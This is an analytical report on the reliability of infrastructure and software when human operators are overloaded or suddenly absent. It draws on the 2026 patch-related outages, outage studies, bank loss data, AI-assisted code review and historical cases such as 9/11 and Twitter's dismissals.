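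Neither the FAA nor L3Harris attributed the fault to AI or to a security patch. It occurred during an ordinary upgrade on an old network, and Duffy said that technicians had done the same work thousands of times without a problem. People who knew which two sites to disconnect ended the outage in under five hours, but it disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

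### JPMorgan Chase: how one bank's fault delayed payments at others

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, took longer than usual to complete transactions. It blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning machines the bank runs itself rather than renting from a cloud provider. Transactions were posting normally by about 6:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to International Business Times UK's *US Bank Outages*.

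Customers of other banks noticed problems too. U.S. Bank, PNC and Capital One said their own systems were working or were not directly affected. Many of the delayed payments went through Zelle, a network for sending money between people at different American banks. Zelle also said it was operating normally.

All of these statements can be true because a payment between two banks needs both of them. Suppose a U.S. Bank customer sends $100 to a friend at Chase. Zelle carries the message but holds no money, so U.S. Bank has to take $100 from one account and Chase has to add $100 to the other. If Chase's systems are slow, the second step is delayed. The sender sees a late payment in U.S. Bank's app and may well think the problem is at U.S. Bank. A payment from U.S. Bank to PNC doesn't involve Chase, so it should go through as usual.

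Only transfers to or from Chase slowed down, so the harm to each bank depended on how much of its business involved Chase. Unlike the nodes in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the other banks kept working and did not pass the delay on. A fault lasting many days might be different, because a bank that keeps waiting for money may run short of it.

Wells Fargo may be an exception. Daitzman reports in *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* that it acknowledged technical problems, while Bank of America said its own systems had operated normally. It is unclear whether Wells Fargo had a fault of its own or was describing delays that began at Chase.

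An unnamed person told Reuters that the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, called lenders within minutes to check that the problem was contained, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*.

### Who blamed rushed patches, and on what evidence

The evidence of a link to patching is strongest for the NSA's outage. On 17 November Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that security patches had caused outages, including at the NSA, after somebody found a vulnerability in PHP, open-source software that runs many websites (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). People familiar with the matter told two other outlets that he was right, but it remained unknown whether AI or a person had found the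 flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

Clayton was less direct a day later, before a House committee. Representative Dan Goldman asked him several times whether the NSA's own upgrades were responsible. Clayton said there was no sign of outside interference and talked about maintenance in general terms, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. He called the week's events "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

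The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found. Stanciuc, who covered the report for The Next Web, notes that her outlet did not verify it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches. Warner's office may have heard this in the same private talks, so it is not necessarily an independent source.

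Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, then said publicly that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was causing the recent glitches at banks (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His statement carries considerable weight because he runs a very large bank and spoke under his own name. But his own bank had described its systems as normal on 16 November, and he is not responsible for JPMorgan's, so his remark is better evidence about the pressure on banks in general than about what broke at Chase.

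JPMorgan blamed a bug and did not mention a patch. An FBI official traced the fault to a software release that the bank had rolled out earlier that Monday, according to Outlook India. That release could equally have been a rushed security fix or a new feature. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asked about the bank's trouble, compared patches to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm. Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) notes that nobody had independently established a patch failure.

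The OCC could settle whether AI played a part in the JPMorgan outage. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the outage an "isolated incident" but plans a thorough review, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026). The bank's records should show what the release contained, whether it fixed a security flaw, who or what found the flaw, and how long staff tested the fix.

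Clayton's testimony and the patch story are compatible, although people argued as if they conflicted. Several organisations can break their own systems in the same week because all of them are patching quickly, without any one failure causing the next. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reports that officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. The organisations would share the pressure to patch quickly, as several banks in London shared a cloud provider. On present evidence, that pressure may explain the NSA's outage and perhaps those at the banks, but it does not explain Microsoft's or the FAA's.

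### More fixes than staff can test

The rise in patches is much better documented than its role in any single outage. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Stanciuc. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 in November, almost 20 times the number a year earlier. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck said that 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly documented in 2026 and that attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of them.

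By those figures, attackers used about one flaw in 75. Staff could have safely delayed most of the fixes they rushed out, if they had known which ones. Identifying those fixes requires knowing which systems an attacker can reach and what else depends on them, and operators seldom write this knowledge down.

More fixes mean a higher risk of failure, even if each fix is no riskier than before. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a given bank. The chance of at least one such failure is then 1.7% in a month with 170 fixes and 13% in a month with 1,400. Over a year at those monthly rates, the chances are about 18% and 81%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and no bank uses every product that Microsoft fixes. The real chance per fix may also have gone up, because staff have less time to test each one.

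According to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff working on patches and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, increasing the number of people by a third. Microsoft's October count of fixes was eight times the previous year's. The two increases don't measure the same work, since one update can install hundreds of fixes at once, but the contractors start without knowing the bank's systems.

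Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but Shah's approver lacks the information even when alert. Shah sells AI products, and several of the others who commented sell security or network software, so they stand to gain if companies see a need for better tools.

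In these accounts, operators were present but overloaded. Bank of America was adding people, Microsoft's engineers filled 11 chats, and L3Harris had staff who could find and disconnect the faulty sites. Without operators there would be no rushed patches, but the known flaws would stay open to attackers who also have AI. The November outages cannot show how quickly those unpatched flaws would do more damage than the patches did.

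Experts also disagree about how long the overload will last. Shah calls it a failure of implementation, which suggests that companies could fix it by organising the work better. Steinhauer considers it a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack, and hopes that the number of new flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair their old software. That depends on staff removing flaws faster than new AI-written code adds them, and Steinhauer gives no figures for either rate.

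## Counts across many outages and bank losses

Single outages show that automation sometimes fails in ways that only people can repair, but they do not show how often this happens. To find out, researchers study many outages and count them by cause and by how they were repaired.

### 597 outages that made the news

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied outages from 2009 to 2015 at 32 internet services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. For each service and month, they searched the web for outages and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages. At least four of them checked each outage and labelled its causes, effects and repair, using a label only where a report gave concrete information. The figures are a decade old and are useful mainly as history.

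The reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages and described the repair for only 24%, or about 143. In that group, staff mostly fixed hardware (22%), fixed software (22%) or restored data (14%). They also added capacity, reversed a software change, corrected a setting or restarted something. In the remaining 12%, the fault lay in another service and they had to wait.

People appear to have ended nearly every one of these outages because Gunawi and colleagues used "fix procedures" to mean manual repairs, which left out faults that software repaired automatically. The count shows what kind of work people do once automation has failed. Restarts, probably the easiest repair to automate, made up only 4%.

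The researchers also asked why services with so many backups still go down. For a backup to help, software has to detect the fault and switch over, and the backup itself has to work. They found outages that began at each of these steps. People also made some outages worse. In February 2010, for example, Google took longer to recover from a power failure because its on-call staff had not had enough training for that kind of failure.

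Almost half of the services averaged at least three reported outages a year, or one about every 120 days. That is somewhat more frequent than the invented rate of one fault every 200 days in the earlier calculation of a month without repairs. The comparison is rough because many of these outages affected only part of a service, and because the most common known cause was upgrades, which would stop without operators.

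### 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams

A company's internal records contain more information than news reports do. In *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft studied 152 post-incident reports on recent serious failures of Teams, which had hundreds of millions of users. They recorded the cause of each incident, how monitoring performed, how engineers restored the service and what delayed them. The engineer Andrey Satarin presents their figures in slides with the same title (2023).

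| How the incident ended | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|
| Engineers reversed a recent change | 22.4% |
| A change to the infrastructure, such as more servers or rerouted traffic | 21.1% |
| An external fix | 15.8% |
| A corrected setting | 13.2% |
| An ad-hoc fix | 11.8% |
| A fix to the code | 7.9% |
| The problem was transient | 7.9% |

If "transient" means that the problem passed without a repair, only 12 of the 152 incidents ended by themselves. Some infrastructure changes may have been automatic, so probably 70% to 92% of the incidents needed a person. Of these counts, this one comes closest to measuring how often people must step in, but it covers only serious incidents.

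Most of the repairs did not need a new understanding of the program. Bugs in code or settings caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended nearly 80% of all incidents without fixing code or settings. In Microsoft's own summary, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), the 80% covers only the incidents that began with such bugs, but Satarin's arithmetic fits all 152. Reversing a change is quick because an engineer only has to know which change to undo, not why it failed. Somebody still has to correct the bug later, and Naur's argument applies to that work.

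Monitoring missed the problem in about 36% of incidents, because nobody had set up a suitable monitor, the monitor had a bug, or monitors could not detect that kind of fault. Automation cannot repair a fault it has not detected, and in these cases a customer or an engineer presumably raised the alarm.

In about 30% of incidents, engineers had found the cause, but poor documentation or procedures, slow deployment or manual work delayed the repair. A complex cause was the main reason for delay in only 7%. The researchers could not tell what had caused the delay in more than a quarter of incidents, so both figures may be too low. These findings suggest that written instructions matter a great deal, and that gaps in them would hurt new staff more than experienced staff. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues matched more than 4,000 of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides to 17,000 incidents.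 They describe the guides as often incomplete, and engineers had to interpret and carry out the steps by hand.

Slow manual deployment prolonged about 16 incidents, and in about four of these, engineers wanted automatic steps such as rebooting machines or moving traffic. In 15% of all incidents, the researchers found no automation that would have helped.

### Data centres and the share of human error

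The Uptime Institute, an American organisation that advises data-centre companies, publishes a yearly count of outages that covers buildings, power and cooling as well as software. Its latest edition, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, reports that outages per site have fallen for a fifth year in a row, though more slowly than before. In the previous edition, 53% of the companies surveyed had had an outage in the past three years, compared with 60% in 2022 and 78% in 2020, according to ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*. Robb (2026), in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*, reports that 57% of major incidents now cost more than $100,000.

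Uptime's best-known figure is that people play a part in 66% to 80% of serious incidents. Gunawi and colleagues attributed only 14 outages to human error, 4% of the causes they recorded and about 6% of the outages with a known cause. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Uptime counts indirect roles, which could include a manager approving a bad procedure, while Gunawi and colleagues required a reported operator mistake. Companies may also prefer to report a "configuration problem" rather than an operator's mistake. The services differ as well, since data centre technicians handle electrical equipment that most software engineers never touch.

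Neither figure measures how many outages would be avoided if the operators left, since a generator that nobody maintains eventually fails too. Staff not following procedures was still the main cause of human-error outages in 2026, according to the Uptime Institute. The share of human-error outages with this cause had risen by ten percentage points in the previous edition, according to FMLink's *Uptime's 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks* (2025). Staff may skip procedures because they don't know them, are in a hurry or think they know better, and the published figures do not separate these reasons.

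According to the 2026 edition, outside providers such as cloud, telecommunications and data-centre companies accounted for about two-thirds of the publicly reported outages that Uptime has tracked over nine years. Large providers attract more press coverage, so the true share may be lower. Yet the same edition reports that fewer companies now assess systemic third-party risk, the danger that many firms depend on the same supplier. The London banks whose services failed together in October 2026 shared a supplier in this way.

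### The faults that nobody records

Like company reports, these counts rarely include faults that software repairs. Statisticians call this selection, because the thing researchers want to measure affects which faults they see. Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge that small, short outages often go unreported. The Teams study took only serious incidents and left out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete. Microsoft also had tools that prevented or repaired many problems before they became incidents. Uptime uses news and social media, its own surveys, and information from its members, so its counts depend on what people noticed and remembered.

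Counts based on written reports can greatly overstate how often faults need a person. Suppose a cloud service has 10,000 faults a year, of which software repairs 9,900 and people repair 100. If there are reports on 20 of the faults people repaired and one of those software repaired, a researcher who reads all 21 would conclude that about 95% of faults need a person, when the true share is 1%.

For predicting what would happen without operators, the number of faults that need people matters more than their share. The true share in this example is lower than the reported one, but if the operators left, the service would still have 100 unrepaired faults a year, about two a week, some of them minor. Only 20 of these appear in the reports, which leave out faults that an engineer fixed before customers noticed. Selection therefore makes the record overstate the share of faults that need people,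 but it can also make the record understate their number.

A company could use its logs to count every automatic restart, failover and retry in a month, and every time a person stepped in. It would then have to classify the human interventions by what would have happened without them. None of the public sources used here contains such a count. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas American regulators evaluate the reliability of cars.

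### Banks with more AI specialists lost more money

Bank supervisors have a fuller record. Large American banks must report operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events such as fraud, to the Federal Reserve. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses 259,408 of these losses, each of at least $20,000, from 36 bank holding companies between 2010 and 2018. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets. Two earlier studies that relied on public information had about 7,300 and 2,400 losses, which gives some idea of how much the public record leaves out.

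McLemore and Mihov measured a bank's AI investment by the share of its staff with AI skills, which other researchers had worked out from online résumés and job advertisements. The average was 0.065, presumably a percentage, which would be 65 people in a bank with 100,000 staff. They then compared banks within the same quarter, allowing for differences in size, growth, profitability, risk and type of business.

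Banks lost an average of $2.81 per $10,000 of assets each quarter. Each extra unit of AI share was associated with $6.39 more in losses per $10,000 of assets. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations, was 0.107 units, which corresponds to $0.68 more in losses, or 24% of the average. For the median bank, with assets of $174 billion, that is about $12 million a quarter. The number of very large losses also rose, by 22% to 30%.

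McLemore and Mihov name three types of loss as the drivers: external fraud, trouble with clients and products (such as fines for mis-selling), and system failures. System failures are the most relevant here, but they make up only about 1% of the total effect across the seven types of loss. That is roughly $120,000 a quarter for the median bank, and the result is statistically weak. Problems with clients and products account for 35% and external fraud for 25%. The other 39% comes almost entirely from internal fraud and processing errors, where the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data record only the bank's losses, and customers may lose far more than the bank does from a day without card payments.

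It is harder to establish how far AI caused the losses. Banks with more losses might have hired AI specialists to reduce them, or something else, such as a preference for complicated business, might explain both. McLemore and Mihov therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects AI hiring but should not affect losses in any other way. They chose the share of a bank's technical staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. Banks with more of these graduates could recruit more easily when demand for AI skills rose sharply a few years later. The estimated effect of AI hiring on losses was also positive with this method, and twice as large as the simple estimate.

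That supports a causal reading, but the instrument has one fixed value per bank, so the method in effect compares 36 banks. Banks with ties to leading research universities may also differ in other ways. The result held in every check that controlled for universities' strength in computer science, local labour markets, earlier losses or region. In a separate test that compared each bank with itself over time, the effect remained but was about a third smaller.

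McLemore and Mihov also found that losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff but showed no lasting increase, which suggests temporary problems rather than permanent damage. Future increases in AI staff did not significantly predict current losses, and they conclude that this rules out reverse causality. That conclusion is too strong, because one of these estimates was about half the size of the significant one, and with so few banks a real effect of that size could go undetected.

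McLemore and Mihov suggest, as one possible explanation, that reduced human oversight may delay the discovery of faults, but they did not test this. Their measure counts the specialists a bank employed, not the operators it had replaced, and the data end before banks could use today's AI models. Banks with stronger risk management had smaller extra losses, although the risk management index covered only 17 of the 36 banks and stopped in 2013. By contrast, the paper also cites Han and colleagues, who found that AI helped firms recover faster from natural disasters.

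### Twice as many code changes at one company

Evidence on the current generation of AI tools comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for others to check, and merging adds it to the product. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

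The firm's output came close to double in April 2026, the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, by the firm's own labels. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The share of changes that developers reverted, meaning undid after merging, stayed flat, and so did later fixes, which suggests that AI-written code was not simply worse. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not about the exact size of the gain, because developers chose when to start using it.

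This is good evidence against a simple decline in quality, but reverts record only faults that somebody has noticed. AI's share of the firm's code rose most steeply only after November 2025, so slow faults may not have had time to appear. The Microsoft defect behind the outage of November 2026 had been in place for more than three months. As with the security patches, more changes also mean more faults in total, even if the rate per change stays constant. There were almost no gains in the firm's old code, so the result may not carry over to a bank with decades-old systems.

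Code review changed much more than the revert rate did. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm encouraged AI use and set no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat it as a favourable case.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares 224 organisations with AI projects and finds a similar but milder pattern. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers have less time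 for all changes, although some developers may have used AI without leaving a trace.

Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, as He and colleagues note from earlier research, so a team's revert rate can stay steady while fewer of its members learn how the system works.

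## Cases in which operators were suddenly absent

In nearly all the outages described so far, the people who understood the system were at work or could reach it within hours. In a few cases, an attack, a pandemic, mass dismissals or the departure of volunteers took operators away at short notice. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence on the sudden loss of operators, although none of them removed everybody.

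### Cantor Fitzgerald, September 2001

Cantor Fitzgerald, a broker of US government bonds, had its headquarters near the top of the World Trade Center's north tower. All 658 people in its office on the morning of 11 September 2001 died, about two-thirds of its workforce, according to FIA's *Remembering September 11*. The firm's technology subsidiary, eSpeed, lost a third of its employees and half of its senior leaders, according to Finextra's *Lutnick vows eSpeed will become a "business miracle"*. Gibson (2001), in *eSpeed Lifts Cantor Fitzgerald*, counts 150 IT workers among the dead, though his total of 733 deaths is an early figure.

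Cantor Fitzgerald was taking orders for Treasuries again 47 hours after the plane struck on 11 September 2001. The firm had built data centres in New Jersey and London after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. It regularly rotated work between them and the New York centre, so London took over automatically, according to The Washington Times (2002). Staff had therefore already tried the switch many times, whereas RBS had never tested the software rollback that failed in 2012.

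Enough people also survived to run the recovery. Many of the technology staff usually arrived after 9:00, and the plane hit at 8:46. Joseph Noviello, who led the recovery from the New Jersey data centre, had joined Cantor in 1995, according to Institutional Investor's *Joseph Noviello of eSpeed keeping faith keeping focus*. *Attacks emphasise need for continuity planning* reports that Cantor and eSpeed kept trading in Europe and Asia throughout. The American bond market stayed closed until 13 September, which gave Cantor time to be ready when trading resumed. In an ordinary week, a 47-hour outage would have lost a broker two days of business to its rivals.

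Cantor shut down most of its voice brokerage, which matched buyers and sellers by telephone and had handled roughly a quarter of all Treasury trades made outside exchanges. Its electronic business, eSpeed, returned within two days. The difference may not be due to automation alone, because eSpeed kept two-thirds of its staff while the attack wiped out the voice brokers.

### Bank of New York: bonds and payments that did not arrive

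Bank of New York's main problem was its communications. The bank moved money among more than 7,000 banks and processed at least half of the government securities traded in the United States, according to Investment Executive's *Wall Street feels effects of a clearing backlog*. IPE reports that the collapse of the towers cut many telephone and data lines in Lower Manhattan, where the bank had its operations. Executives also blamed the communications systems of the bank's suppliers, according to PLANSPONSOR. The bank's staff, like Facebook's engineers in 2021, still knew how to do their jobs but had lost the connections they needed.

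Other banks were affected because banks make payments mostly with the money they receive. A bank that holds $1 billion, owes $5 billion and expects $5 billion from a bank whose lines are down can pay only $1 billion. The banks waiting for the other $4 billion may then hold back payments of their own. *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*, by McAndrews and Potter, describes this breakdown, in which many banks ran short of money. Some banks had working backup systems but could not connect them to Fedwire, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*.

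Fedwire and CHIPS, the other main network for large dollar payments, both kept running, according to the New York Fed. The Federal Reserve ended the shortage by lending freely until banks could pay each other again. It could do this because it was outside the affected banks and still had staff, working systems and the authority to act. This is a clearer case of trouble spreading from one institution to others than the RBS failure.

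Trouble in the bond market lasted longer. A settlement fail occurs when a seller does not deliver a bond on the agreed day. Fleming and Garbade report in *When the Back Office Moved to the Front Burner* that fails in Treasuries rose from $1.7 billion a day in the week before the attacks to $190 billion a day in the week ending 19 September. The previous record in data going back to 1994 was $35 billion.

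Some repurchase agreements, which are short loans secured by bonds, failed to settle after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because information that only brokers had was lost. Market participants had agreed on about $500 billion of these loans before trading stopped that day. To settle one, the borrower sends the bonds to the broker's account at a clearing bank, and the broker tells the bank where to send them next. Several brokers had offices in the World Trade Center towers, and the attack destroyed their records before they had passed on all these instructions. The bonds stayed in the brokers' accounts or went back to the borrowers. The dealers could not easily sort out the trades themselves, because dealers who trade through a broker often don't learn who is on the other side.

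Fails remained high for weeks, for a different reason. A seller who is missing a bond can normally borrow one by lending cash against it, and earns interest on the cash. When too many sellers want to borrow the same bond, that interest falls almost to zero, and the seller loses nothing more by not delivering. Sellers then have little reason to borrow the bond and end the chain of fails. This resembles a metastable failure, because the fails continued after the lines and records had stopped being the main problem. The Federal Reserve relaxed the limits on its bond lending, but this was not enough. On 4 October the Treasury sold another $6 billion of the ten-year note, which raised the amount in circulation from $12 billion to $18 billion and made borrowing it worthwhile again.

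Institutional Investor's *Clearing and present dangers* quotes a consultant who credits "unprecedented acts of cooperation" among firms for the market's return within days. He also feared that an attack on JPMorgan Chase's site in Brooklyn could have brought down the whole financial system, since dealers relied on that bank and Bank of New York to settle their trades. The Federal Reserve (2004) warned that if either bank left the business, voluntarily or not, the disruption could reach markets around the world.

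### A pandemic on paper, and a real one

In 2007, American officials and financial firms rehearsed a less violent loss of staff, caused by a flu pandemic. The U.S. Treasury's *FBIIC/FSSCC Pandemic Flu Exercise* (2007) reports that the exercise ran from 24 September to 12 October and that 2,775 organisations registered, 62% of them banks or credit unions. The scenario began with bird flu spreading between people in five American cities. As it developed, participants received news about absent workers, transport, supplies and markets, and answered questions about their plans, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic drill for financial sector finds planning gaps*.

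*US releases in-depth results of pandemic outbreak exercise* (2008) reports that the scenario squeezed a wave of about 12 weeks into three and tested firms against an absence rate of 49%. This was harsh compared with earlier estimates from an industry council, the FSSCC, which suggested that illness might keep 20% to 30% of staff away at some point during an outbreak, but only 10% to 15% on any given day. Those estimates left out people who stayed at home to look after relatives.

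Afterwards, 12% of firms called their plans very effective, 56% moderately effective and 28% minimally effective, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Pandemic tests confirm the worst*. Supervisors later concluded that the sector was better prepared than they had first feared. These results reflect firms' own expectations, since the exercise consisted largely of questions to people who were at their desks. A firm that did not know which of its staff were irreplaceable could not have reported that weakness.

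The 2020 pandemic emptied offices far more thoroughly than the exercise had assumed. In the exercise, absent staff could not work, but during the pandemic most bank office staff kept working from home. The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor in March and continued trading electronically. The pandemic therefore tested remote access well but gave only weak evidence about what happens when operators' knowledge is missing.

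### The people who hold the internet's root key

One system did not allow its operators to work from home. Domain names depend on the root zone, a short directory at the top of DNS that tells computers where to find .com, .uk and the rest. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that computers can recognise forged answers. Two kinds of key produce the signatures for the root:

1. A zone signing key signs the directory itself every day.
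2. A key signing key vouches for the zone signing keys. Staff take it out of its protected storage only at a ceremony, normally held every three months, and use it to make enough signatures for the next three months.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key signing key in secure devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A device works only when enough members of a named group of outside experts take part (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). The experts live in different parts of the world and meet only for ceremonies, which makes it hard for one person, government or disaster to gain control of the key or destroy access to it. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes this spread as deliberate.

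In spring 2020 the experts could not safely travel to the April ceremony. Without new signatures, the existing ones would eventually expire, and computers that check signatures would reject genuine answers from the root. According to Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages", which could have begun in July.

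ICANN had a few weeks to prepare. It moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its staff. Four of the experts sent in the keys to their safe-deposit boxes for staff members to use (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). On 23 April a small group signed for three quarters instead of one, up to the end of March 2021 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). ICANN then released the signatures in stages to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, announced on 16 November that Verisign had received the last set.

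The experts authorized use of the key, but other people already knew how to run the ceremony, so the experts were easy to replace once they agreed to send their credentials. Had they all died suddenly, the keys to their boxes might have been hard to find, and the problem would have had to be solved before the existing signatures expired. The ceremony also depended on ordinary equipment. The Register reported that an earlier one was delayed because staff could not open a safe. Signing nine months ahead is an easy way to prepare for a long absence, but the longer signatures remain valid, the longer a thief could misuse them.

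### Twitter after the dismissals

Twitter, now called X, is the main counter-example to the fear that systems will fail when their operators suddenly leave. The service kept running after the company lost about four-fifths of its staff in less than six months. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. Many more resigned in November after he demanded long hours at high intensity. In April 2023, he told the BBC that the company had about 1,500 employees left, down from just under 8,000 when he took over.

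Twitter ran less reliably at first. NetBlocks, which tracks internet disruptions, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. In early March, links and images stopped working for many users after engineers changed the interface that other programs use to access Twitter's data. Musk said that a small change had had very large effects and that the code would eventually need a complete rewrite. Naur would have expected this kind of trouble, since the program worked until somebody changed it without fully understanding it.

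Lost knowledge may not have caused the outages. The new owner was also introducing features and cutting costs quickly, which could have caused outages even with a full staff. The 8,000 employees included salespeople and content moderators as well as operators, so the share of operators who left may have been smaller or larger than four-fifths. Claims about AWS's staff departures have the same problem.

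Twitter's survival still counts against the strongest version of the claim, that a large online service collapses within days of losing most of its staff. But the remaining staff had the passwords, could choose what to work on and could contact former colleagues. Within days of the first cuts, the company asked some dismissed employees to return. Twitter could also tolerate faults that a bank could not. A user who fails to post can try again later, but a bank has to find and reverse a payment that goes through twice.

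### Who knows the software under the operating system

Linux and the thousands of programs packaged with it are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. Many depend on a few volunteers, who can leave without notice. Researchers measure this dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's history of changes. They first score how well each developer is likely to know each file:

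score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. Suppose Ana created a file and then changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times and Cora changed it once. Ana scores 5.0, Ben 5.8 and Cora 2.4. To count as an author, a developer must score at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score, so Ana and Ben qualify and Cora does not. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

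Of 133 popular projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. Linux had the highest, at 57, even without its drivers for particular devices. The measure depends heavily on which files it includes. Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them. In 47% of the projects that gave a clear answer, developers did not think that losing the people identified would cause trouble, mostly because others could take over. One remarked that even the original author must approach old enough code "with essentially fresh eyes", so people who stay can forget too.

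Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, and Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, later studied what happened to projects when every developer counted in the truck factor left. Both studies counted a project as having survived if it later gained a new key developer.

| | Avelino and colleagues (2019) | Nourry and colleagues (2024) |
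|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| How they chose them | Among the most popular in six programming languages | At least 20 users' "stars" and 10 contributors |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Survived the loss | 41% | 27% |

Popularity alone cannot explain the gap between 16% and 90%. In the 2019 study, a developer counted as having left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a project's only developer stopped and nobody else changed the code afterwards, the loss was not counted. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who made no changes for a year, which includes those developers but also people who took a long break. The 90% figure is closer to how often small projects go quiet, and the 16% figure is closer to how often popular projects carry on without their main developers. Neither figure measures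 how often the code stopped working, because an abandoned program usually keeps running on the machines that have it.

In the 2019 study, a single new key developer saved 86% of the projects that survived, and 64% of the rescues happened within a year. About half of the surviving projects relied only on previous contributors. Of the 32 rescuers who explained their motives, 17 stepped in because they were using the software themselves. That is encouraging for programs that banks and cloud providers depend on, since these companies have a reason to step in and money to pay someone. Five of 27 rescuers struggled to get access to the project's main repository, so credentials were an obstacle here too.

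In *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025) ranked the 82,011 packages of NixOS, a version of Linux, by how much other packages depend on them, and examined 165 near the top. The most common type of backer was a single person with no identifiable employer. Yet in the median project, six people had written 80% of the changes. That count covers each project's whole history, so many of those six may have left, which would reconcile the two findings.

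A replacement can also be malicious. An attacker spent a long time earning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, and gained control over the code. The attacker then added a backdoor into other people's computers, which was discovered in 2024. A company that suddenly lost its operators would face the same risk if it hurriedly gave strangers its passwords.

Even a well-maintained program needs operators to install its fixes. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, in 2014, about 300,000 vulnerable servers were online. Six years later, about 200,000 still were, according to Tatschner and colleagues. Many operators had perhaps forgotten that the machines existed, though they had not died or resigned en masse.

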